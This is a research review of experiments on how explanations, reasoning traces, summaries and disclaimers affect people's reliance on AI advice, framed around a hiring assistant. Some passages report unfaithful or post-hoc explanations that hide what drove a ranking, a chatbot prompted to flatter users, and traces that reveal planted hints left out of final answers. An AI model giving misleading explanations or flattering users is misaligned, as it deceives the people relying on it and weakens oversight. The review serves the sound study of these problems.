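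People were also too reluctant to switch to the AI's answer. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right roughly 62 percent of the time, and their final answers were right about 52 percent of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. A warning that made them more cautious about the AI would probably have made their decisions worse. However, the AI advisers in these datasets included a logistic regression and a deepfake detector, and people may be more easily swayed by a chatbot that argues for its answers.

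People can also change their first answer for reasons other than the advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. When neither the players nor the AI had been right at first, the final answer was right in 5.5 percent of cases. The players cannot have copied those answers from the AI. To test a guardrail, experimenters should randomly assign people to see the same advice with or without the guardrail. Both groups then get a second look, so a difference between them is evidence of the guardrail's effect.

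The two-stage design also changes the situation it is meant to represent. Bo and colleagues, who used it to compare three guardrails, argue that paid participants who see the advice at once have little reason to engage with the question, which makes over-reliance look artificially high. That concern is fair for paid participants, but a recruiter who bought the assistant to save time and opens its ranking before any résumé is in much the same position. A two-stage experiment may therefore underestimate her over-reliance.

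An experiment that scores answers one by one also misses decisions people make without looking at an answer. Gor and colleagues call this delegation. In part of each game, the AI teammates could answer on their own, and the players could mute them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AI active, but 73 percent of the muting decisions came later than the best moment. For an employer, the equivalent decision is whether to let the assistant reject applicants before any recruiter sees them. A persuasive explanation read in March could affect that decision in June, and such an experiment would not detect the effect.

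### Why trust ratings and behaviour differ

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis describe how either can occur without the other. A recruiter with 300 applications to sort by evening may distrust a system and still have to use it. Someone else may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, even though it has seldom changed her decisions. A trust rating also sums up the whole system in one number, but appropriate reliance depends on treating individual answers differently.

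Ratings of helpfulness can also mislead. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants judged answers less accurately when they had rated the model's reasoning trace as helpful.

Confidence ratings are more useful if people give one for every judgement, because experimenters can then compare each rating with the result. A person, or a model that states its confidence, is well calibrated if judgements made with 70 percent confidence turn out right about 70 percent of the time. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A recruiter who knows that half the assistant's answers are wrong, and so gives each one a 50 percent chance of being right, is perfectly calibrated but does not know which to reject.

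Many experiments record confidence on a five-point scale, which does not translate into percentages. Bo and colleagues instead check how confidence changes after people see the advice. If it rises more after wrong decisions than after right ones, there is a serious problem, though the scale cannot measure its size.

### Is the answer right, or is the explanation faithful?

All the measures so far concern the answer. A guardrail may help the recruiter judge the ranking without showing her what produced it, or the reverse. If the assistant has to quote the résumé for every reason, she can catch a miscounted year of experience but may still not suspect that A's name mattered. A notice that names can affect rankings might make her suspect this without helping her judge which candidate is stronger.

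An experimenter can score people's judgements of an answer only by knowing the correct answer, which is why so many studies use exam questions. Scoring people's beliefs about the model only requires rerunning it on changed inputs, as in the name swap. In hiring, this makes beliefs about the model easier to test than judgements of its answers.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a related question. The experimenters then ask the model that question to check the prediction. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, the reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

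In one case, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find. The facts in the explanation were sound, but the explanation still misled readers about how the model would answer a related question.

Their main measure is:

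precision = (predictions that match the model's actual answer) ÷ (changed questions for which the explanation supports a prediction)

Paid annotators made the predictions for yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Precision was between 77 and 84 percent for explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where random guessing would give 50. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, so the measure does detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with plausibility (0.012), although the people rating plausibility agreed with each other moderately well (0.388). An employer therefore can't tell whether explanations give recruiters a true picture of the model by asking whether the explanations sound convincing.

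The formula has a serious gap as a test of guardrails. Chen and colleagues told annotators to predict an answer only where the explanation logically implied one, and dropped the other questions. "A has less experience" implies nothing about names, so the question of what happens when A's name changes would be dropped. The test would then miss any effect of the name that the explanation left out, which is the omission that matters most to the recruiter.

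A test for the hiring assistant should keep such questions. Recruiters could read a ranking and its reasons, with or without the guardrail, and say which of twenty changes would reverse the order. Some changes would alter a candidate's experience and others the name or address. The employer would then rerun the ranking with each change. The d′ formula works here as well. The share of real reversals that recruiters predicted replaces the share of right answers accepted, and the share of harmless changes they wrongly expected to reverse the order replaces the share of wrong answers accepted. A blanket disclaimer might lead recruiters to expect more reversals whether or not they occur, which would raise both shares and leave d′ unchanged.

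Such a test also needs predictions from people who have not read the explanation, because a well-informed person may guess correctly without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Part of that small gain in accuracy may have come from considering each question a second time rather than from the explanation.

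The volunteers' notes show how an explanation can mislead. One volunteer expected GPT-4 to call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth present this as an example of a persuasive detail that gave no real information about the model's next answer.

The result also depends on how the experimenters change the question. When they changed a word such as "all" to "some", people predicted the model's answer correctly more than 80 percent of the time, with or without the explanation. When the new question reversed an assumption in the old one, accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, at 36 percent without the explanation and 40 percent with it.

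Language models are cheaper than human readers for these tests, but it is doubtful that they are a good substitute. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. In Hong and Roth's study, which gave people freer instructions, a model judge matched the human predictions only about 60 percent of the time. Explanations also improved the model judges' accuracy by about 15 to 30 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for people. Part of that difference may arise because the model judges could decline to guess, and did so less often when they had explanations. The difference is still a reason for caution about *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, whose encouraging results came from models predicting other models.

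Even with human readers, prediction tests faithfulness only indirectly. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw parameters are a perfectly faithful account of it, yet nobody could predict anything by reading them. Hong and Roth add that an explanation may improve predictions and still be an after-the-fact justification.

No one appears to have published a count of the user studies that measure people's understanding of the model in this way. The objective measures that Raees and Papangelis compare in their review, such as final accuracy, agreement and switching, all concern the answer. In older experiments, including one by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal in 2020, people tried to predict models' outputs using other kinds of explanation. For explanations that language models write about their own answers, the clearest examples are the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Hong and Roth, and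 neither tested a guardrail.

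## Does showing an explanation or a reasoning trace help people judge the answer?

The employer has to choose whether the hiring assistant shows the ranking alone or adds a post-hoc explanation, the full reasoning trace, or a summary of the trace. The usual argument for showing more is that a recruiter who can read the reasons will notice when they are bad and reject the answer.

Judging an answer by its explanation or reasoning trace takes two abilities, which *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes. One is finding the step where the reasoning goes wrong, and the other is adjusting one's trust to what the display reveals. A recruiter might see that the assistant has miscounted candidate A's years of experience and still accept the ranking because it matches her own impression. Or she might be willing to reject a badly supported ranking but miss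 the miscount.

### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

Chatbots usually add a paragraph of supporting details when they answer a factual question. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these details an explanation, whether or not they describe what produced the answer. To measure the effect of such explanations, the researchers gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

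Each question came with a prepared reply from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. The replies varied in whether the answer was right, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once and never learned which answers were right.

| Contents of the reply | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' answers correct | d′ |
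|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

Kim and colleagues published the agreement rates, and the last two columns are new calculations from them. d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is negative in the top two rows because people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer often sounded more likely.

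Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. They also raised d′ a little, but chance could easily produce a change of that size in this sample. Sources raised d′ about three times as much. In replies without an explanation, adding sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.

The explanations seem to have been of little use as evidence because participants rated the quality of the justification almost the same whether Theta was right or wrong (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7, in replies without sources). Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without any support, 65 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28 percent when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

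The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who saw the links but didn't open any. That comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, because people who click on links may be more careful in other ways. The sources were all real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might make a wrong answer look better supported.

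Three of the twelve explanations written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The reply about Brazil, for example, began with "yes" but then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradictory replies 69.7 percent of the time and with the other explained wrong answers 83.3 percent of the time. Nobody had planted the contradictions, and the three questions where they occurred may have been easier for other reasons, but 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. A developer who polishes explanations without correcting the answers could remove one of the few cues that readers use.

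Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them at least partly took its replies as an account of how the system had reached its answers, particularly when the replies went step by step or cited sources. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea. A recruiter without that knowledge is likely to read "A has less experience" as a report of what happened inside the assistant.

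### Can readers spot a false or flawed explanation?

Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful, but an untruthful one might still read differently. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, had GPT-3.5 write news headlines and justify them. For some responses, they told the model to give a completely false explanation of its choice. The 99 participants imagined they were reporters using an AI assistant to choose a headline. They read the responses one at a time and rated statements such as "I trust this assistant" from 1 to 5.

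Sharma and colleagues found no significant differences in ratings between the eleven styles of response. Average ratings were close to 4. One style contained no reasons, only a claim that the assistant had thought deeply and considered a wide range of possibilities. When participants later compared responses side by side, they ranked the deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones.

The experiment suggests that people can miss a difference in quality when they see only one explanation, as the recruiter does. It does not establish that participants detected unfaithfulness when they could compare responses, because a model that has to invent false reasons may write reasons that suit the headline less well. Sharma and colleagues also had to assume that the ordinary explanations were accurate, which they acknowledge as a key limitation.

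Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in a model's reasoning, so they knew what readers ought to find. They collected 400 social situations, each a picture with a short text, and had the model reason step by step about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact, and in the rest they removed a key step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

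Each of 800 participants saw a single case and said whether the reasoning contained an error. When the reasoning was intact, 15.5 percent still reported an error. When it was flawed, 69.0 percent reported an error for contradictions, 66.3 percent for invented details and only 39.4 percent for missing steps. Against the intact baseline, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5, 1.4 and 0.75, respectively. Asking people whether a text contains an error prompts them to look for one, so they would probably notice fewer in ordinary use, although Park and colleagues regard the question as a test of casual scrutiny.

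Participants also rated how far they agreed with the model's verdict and whether they would trust it to make similar judgements. The two ratings were closely correlated, at 0.82, but flaws that people could see in the reasoning also affected trust. Average trust fell from 3.23 out of 7 for intact reasoning to 2.33 for contradictory reasoning, though only to 2.86 when steps were missing. Park and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that people often base their trust on agreement with the outcome, regardless of flaws in the reasoning.

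Tone also affected whether readers reported errors. Compared with neutral wording, phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds of a report by roughly 40 percent but hardly changed agreement or trust. If the hiring assistant wrote that B was "clearly" the stronger candidate, the recruiter might check the reasons less carefully without trusting the assistant more.

The result for missing steps is the most worrying for hiring, because the assistant's reply leaves out the effect of A's name. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six models produced without tampering. Their participants could use the picture and text in front of them to work out what the reasoning had skipped, but a recruiter can't work out the effect of A's name from the two résumés.

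### Full traces and summaries

A full trace gives the reader more to check but much more to read. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra material is worth reading. They had 559 people in the United States solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with an AI chat window beside the questions. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem and could ask it as much as they liked. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI answered five of the ten correctly.

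| Display | Model | Problems solved (of 10) | Participants' own estimate | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | GPT-5 | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary with answer | GPT-5 | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | gpt-oss-20b | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust but did not change scores. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both groups used the same model. Sessions with summaries averaged 59 minutes, compared with 43 for sessions with the answer only, although some of that time went to extra questions about the reasoning. Summaries might still have changed which answers people accepted, which the total score would not show.

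All three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems, and people who solved more problems did not give noticeably higher estimates. The gap was widest in the group that saw full traces, but only because its members solved fewer problems while giving estimates similar to the others'. Participants who said they planned and monitored their thinking while using AI overestimated slightly more than the rest. An employer should probably not be reassured when recruiters say they check the assistant's reasons carefully.

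The low score with full traces is harder to interpret because that group's conditions differed in more than the display. GPT-5's full traces are not available, so the researchers gave this group a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b. The group also had to press a button to see the model's final answer, which the other groups saw automatically.

Fernandes and colleagues reply that both models scored the same on the chosen problems and that the button, if anything, should have helped by giving people time to think. But two models with the same score can differ in how convincing they are when they are wrong, and the researchers accept that the models' style may have played a part. The button also let people move on without seeing the final answer, so they could have solved fewer problems correctly. The experiment shows that this combination of model, trace and button led to worse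 results than a plain answer from GPT-5, but not that the trace was responsible.

In written responses afterwards, about 35 percent of the full-trace group described the AI mainly as a source of answers, and 21 percent said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. In the summary group, the figures were 27.5 and 29 percent. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden. One person called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to "dumb it down".

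### Do traces persuade without informing?

Palod and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than Fernandes and colleagues do. They argue that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that people accept more answers without getting better at telling which are right. In a 2021 study of other kinds of AI system, Gagan Bansal and colleagues similarly reported that explanations made people agree more with AI recommendations whether or not these were correct.

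Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with either R1's full trace, a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations and the arguments.

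| Display | Right answers accepted | Judgements correct | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 53.3% | 0.19 |
| Explanation for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 58.4% | 0.46 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 52.2% | 0.32 |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 55.2% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

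The first three columns of figures come from the paper. The last two are fresh calculations, not results that Palod and colleagues report. Because half of the answers were right, the share of correct judgements is the average of the share of right answers accepted (which the paper calls recall) and the share of wrong answers rejected. Rearranging this gives:

wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × share of correct judgements

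For the full trace, the calculated share of wrong answers accepted is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552. The paper also reports these shares directly. Its figures differ from the calculated ones by at most about one percentage point, and the d′ values computed from them rank in the same order.

These figures support half of the claim. The trace did persuade people, who accepted 76 percent of the right answers instead of 61 percent, and slightly more of the wrong ones. But acceptance rose far more for right answers, so d′ rose from 0.19 to 0.58. By this measure, the trace was at least as informative as the arguments for and against, which Palod and colleagues describe as the only display that genuinely helped.

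People accepted answers more readily when shown a reasoning trace than when shown arguments for and against the answer. The trace moved their response bias (c) from −0.18 to −0.42, further towards judging answers "correct", while the two-sided arguments left it almost unchanged at −0.19. People separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well with either display. An employer who fears wrong acceptances much more than wrong rejections still has a reason to prefer the two-sided display, because it leaves people less inclined to accept answers than a trace does.

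Some of the paper's text also conflicts with its numbers. Palod and colleagues write that traces and explanations increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. They attribute this to those participants' limited knowledge, although all five groups came from the same pool. They also write that only the two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but summaries also did both, according to the shares printed directly in the paper.

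The study is too small to show whether or not traces help people judge answers. Each display received about 200 judgements, and a gap in d′ as large as the one between 0.19 and 0.58 would arise by chance roughly one time in seven if all the judgements were independent. The judgements were not independent, because each person made eight of them and half of the problems were the same for everyone. The main text reports no significance tests.

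A confused or meandering trace may act as a warning even to someone who cannot follow all of it, much like the contradictions in Theta's replies. After each question, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Those who found the trace helpful accepted 87 percent of the answers, compared with 36 percent for those who didn't. Palod and colleagues note that most answers with an unhelpful trace were wrong. A summariser that condenses a confused trace into a few tidy sentences could remove the warning, although the difference between traces and summaries here is also well within the range of chance.

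The same question produced the study's most informative result about faithfulness. In 83 percent of cases, people said that the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the trace. But R1 had produced the answer, and DeepSeek V3 had written the explanation after receiving only the problem and that answer.

The two experiments with full traces point in different directions, and one likely reason is that their participants differed in how well they could do the task unaided. People working on the LSAT problems could reason for themselves and did better than the AI. Palod and colleagues' participants mostly could not, so those who saw only an answer had little basis for judging it. In the same study, participants who said they already knew the solution judged 80 percent of answers correctly with no explanation, but only 61.5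 percent with arguments for and against. Those who could not solve the problem judged 47 percent correctly with the answer only and 59 percent with the trace. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense. A recruiter who can read two résumés is usually more like the participants who could solve the problem.

### What chat products show

Few people using a commercial chatbot see the displays that these experiments compared. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of the raw traces. Fernandes and colleagues report that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down panel, which users can ignore. An employer who builds on a model that provides full traces, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-20b, can decide what recruiters see, while one who buys access to GPT-5 gets at most a summary.

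When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring traces for signs of misbehaviour as reasons for hiding the raw traces. It argued that a trace reveals more if developers have not trained the model to make it presentable, but it did not want to show users traces produced without that training. These may be good reasons to hide traces, but they are not evidence that summaries help people judge answers.

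None of these experiments tested a fifth display, the optional panel. If people treat it as Kim and colleagues' participants treated links, most will seldom open it. They will still read an explanation, because the answer itself usually includes supporting details. So in a chat product, the realistic alternative to a summary is often a post-hoc justification, and only rarely a bare answer.

Hiding the trace also makes it harder to investigate a decision later. In Young's tests, models acknowledged planted hints far more often in their traces than in their answers, and a summary may omit those acknowledgements. Palod and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to highlight key events and outcomes in under 250 words, and a summary like that could easily leave out a passing remark about a candidate's name.

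### Choosing a display

All of these experiments that scored answers used an AI that was wrong half the time. That makes d′ convenient to measure, but most products that people keep using are wrong less often. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have answered correctly 63 percent of the time with the answer only, 69 percent with sources, 72 percent with an explanation, and 74 percent with both. Explanations overtake sources once the system is right more than about 75 percent of the time, simply because they lead people to agree more often and the system is usually right.

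An explanation that works this way persuades people to rely on an assistant that is usually right. Accepting every answer would have produced a score of 90 percent, so an employer who wants recruiters to use an accurate assistant more could publish its tested accuracy instead. Although the total score rose, explanations still made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, whom Palod and colleagues cite, likewise found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. None of these experiments tested whether people catch an error that appears once in fifty answers, after they have got used to agreeing.

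Showing only the answer makes sense when users can judge it from their own knowledge or from material in front of them. It is a poor safeguard for people who can't. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with 78 percent of wrong answers even when Theta gave nothing to support them. A bare ranking is reasonable for the recruiter if she will read both résumés anyway, but if she won't, leaving out the reasons does not protect her.

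A post-hoc explanation is defensible if it directs her to something she can check, such as A's four years of experience and the line of the advertisement that makes experience relevant. The better results with sources are a reason to make those passages easy to find. The employer should not present the explanation as the reason the model ranked A lower, because people readily read it that way and cannot tell when it is false.

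The case for using summaries as a guardrail is the weakest. In the one sizeable comparison that held the model constant, they raised trust but had no measurable effect on performance. A product can still use them to show that a long task is under way or to let a user notice that the model has misunderstood the request, as long as nobody presents the summary to recruiters as a reason to trust the ranking.

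The full trace is a poor default for someone with 300 applications to sort by evening. It is more useful to someone investigating a single decision, who has time to read it and a specific question to answer. If A complains about her ranking, an investigator might find a remark in the trace about her name or an employment gap that the explanation left out. So an employer whose model provides traces has good reason to store them, even if recruiters never see them. But a trace that doesn't mention her name would not prove that the name had no effect on her ranking.

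## Do disclaimers change what people believe and do?

An employer can put one of three kinds of warning above the hiring assistant's reasons. A generic warning covers everything the assistant writes, such as "AI can make mistakes." A fault warning names a particular weakness, such as "This assistant sometimes misreads dates." An explanation warning covers the reasons but not the ranking, such as "The reasons below may be incomplete or wrong about what affected this ranking."

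The difference matters because a recruiter who mistook an explanation warning for a warning about the ranking might start rejecting good advice.

A brief search found no experiment on explanation warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people use AI systems that can be wrong, and none appears to have tested an explanation warning. The experiments on generic and fault warnings are only indirect evidence about explanation warnings.

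That evidence could overstate or understate the effect of warnings about explanations. People warned about an answer can often check it by working through the problem again. A warning about an explanation may be harder to act on, because redoing a ranking would not reveal what produced the original. But acting on it also takes less work, because the recruiter can accept the ranking and just stop treating the stated reasons as its causes.

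Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things a warning might change: scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, checked and missed the error, or saw no way to check.

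### Generic warnings

Bo and colleagues compared a generic warning with two more elaborate guardrails. They asked 400 people in the United States to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered before and after seeing prepared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

One group saw the plain advice. For a second group, every piece of advice came with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw uncertain words in colour, with dark red for words the model had given a probability below about 37 percent and pink for those between 37 and 61 percent. The fourth group got an implied answer, an argument without its conclusion. For the jars, the researchers deleted the last step of the calculation, so readers had to finish it themselves.

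The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. Advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the answer. For the jars, "followed" means the participant moved more than halfway from their first estimate to the advised number.

| Display | LSAT: followed helpful advice | LSAT: followed unhelpful advice | LSAT: d′ | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice | Jars: d′ |
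|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Uncertain words in colour | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

The percentages come from Bo and colleagues' published reliance rates, and the d′ values are new calculations from those rates. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed good advice slightly more often and bad advice less often. Colouring and implied answers made people follow both good and bad advice less often.

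The disclaimer had a different effect on the jar estimates. People followed both helpful and unhelpful advice a little less, and d′ did not change, as one would expect if the warning made people more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. With the implied answer, people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. Some may have decided that doing the missing calculation was not worth the effort, whatever the quality of the advice.

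The LSAT result is promising but fragile. The disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' main measure, the ratio of the two rates (p = 0.04), but their p-values appear to come from one-sided tests. On one measure, two groups with the same score of 0.8 have a p-value of 0.5, where a two-sided test would give about 1. If the tests were one-sided, a two-sided test of the LSAT result would give roughly 0.08. The task also had only two questions, and the groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

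Bo and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed between tasks because the advice about the jars was longer. Another possible reason is that participants could follow the disclaimer's instruction to verify the advice only on the LSAT questions. A logic question contains everything needed to check an answer, but a photograph of a jar offers little to check a number against, and the researchers had asked participants not to use outside sources.

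If that is right, a reminder to verify the assistant's reasons might help the recruiter check the facts in those reasons, but not what they imply about causes.

The disclaimer had other advantages. On the LSAT questions, it was the only display where following bad advice raised people's confidence significantly less than following good advice did. It also added little reading time, whereas the implied answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars. All three guardrails made the advice seem less helpful, and the coloured words also made it seem less accurate.

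A classroom experiment gives weaker support for generic warnings. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave a tutor built on GPT-4 to students in a databases course at a Canadian university. Of the 219 students enrolled, 199 completed the assignment. They answered a difficult question alone, then could revise their answer with the tutor's help. For about half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check its accuracy.

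The tutor handled the question badly, and students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after they used it. Their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 with the disclaimer and 0.14 without it. The p-value for this difference was 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance, though Bo, Kumar and colleagues write that it demonstrates an effect on behaviour. Students who saw the disclaimer also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22.

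Even a clear difference in scores would have been hard to interpret. The tutor's advice on that question was mostly poor, so a student who ignored it would have done well. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish students who became better at spotting errors from students who became warier of everything. The researchers also created the disclaimer by adding an instruction to the model's prompt, which may have changed the rest of its replies. An employer could isolate the effect of a warning by having the interface add fixed text to otherwise identical answers.

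Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested wording close to what many people see every day. In a randomised trial, 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. They then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, in favour of the other diagnosis. Half also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9 percent of cases with the notice and 15.3 percent without it.

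That paper's title is a little too sweeping. The students seldom took the advice even without a warning, so there was little reliance to reduce. The estimate was also imprecise, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, meaning the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of changing a diagnosis. Since the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial measured how far the advice swayed students but not whether they could tell good advice from bad.

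In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw plain advice followed more than half of the bad advice on the LSAT questions, so a warning had more errors to prevent. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. That seems fair, although the effects look weak partly because small studies could have missed a modest benefit.

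### Warnings that name a fault

A warning might work better if it described what to watch for. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with warnings about sycophancy, or flattery. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

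One group saw no label, and another saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." For the last group, the banner added that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Each banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

The table uses Cohen's d to show differences from the group without a label. Cohen's d, which is not the same as d′, is the difference between two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of −0.18 means the average fell by about a quarter of a point.

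| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it is objective | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
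| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both flattery warnings significantly lowered the four ratings of the chatbot, but neither significantly changed people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive an AI system and how it influences them, and suggest that warnings may give a false sense of protection.

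The gap is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective only if the 95 percent confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair the conflict, the shorter warning's interval extended to 0.17. By that rule, these results are inconclusive. The fall of 0.09 in people's belief that they were in the right is also nearly as large as the statistically significant fall of 0.11 in performance trust.

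The experiment rules out a large benefit from the warnings. If they reduced the chatbot's influence at all, the reduction was probably no more than a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment can't show what share of the chatbot's influence that would be, because it had no neutral chatbot to compare with the flattering one.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked whether people learn a model's limits better by being told about them or by using the model. The study used an image classifier that looks for skin cancer, not a language model. The 418 participants in the United Kingdom each saw 15 of its predictions, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image regions that most influenced the result. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

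Before starting, one group received only basic information. Three other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. The researchers then compared participants' ratings with how well the model had performed on the cases those participants saw.

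Only the group warned about the distortions differed from the basic-information group with any regularity, and only in ratings of individual predictions. The study describes this effect as reliable in its abstract but inconsistent in its discussion. The warned group also did not differ significantly from people who had seen both sorts of example without the warning, so the warning itself may have added little.

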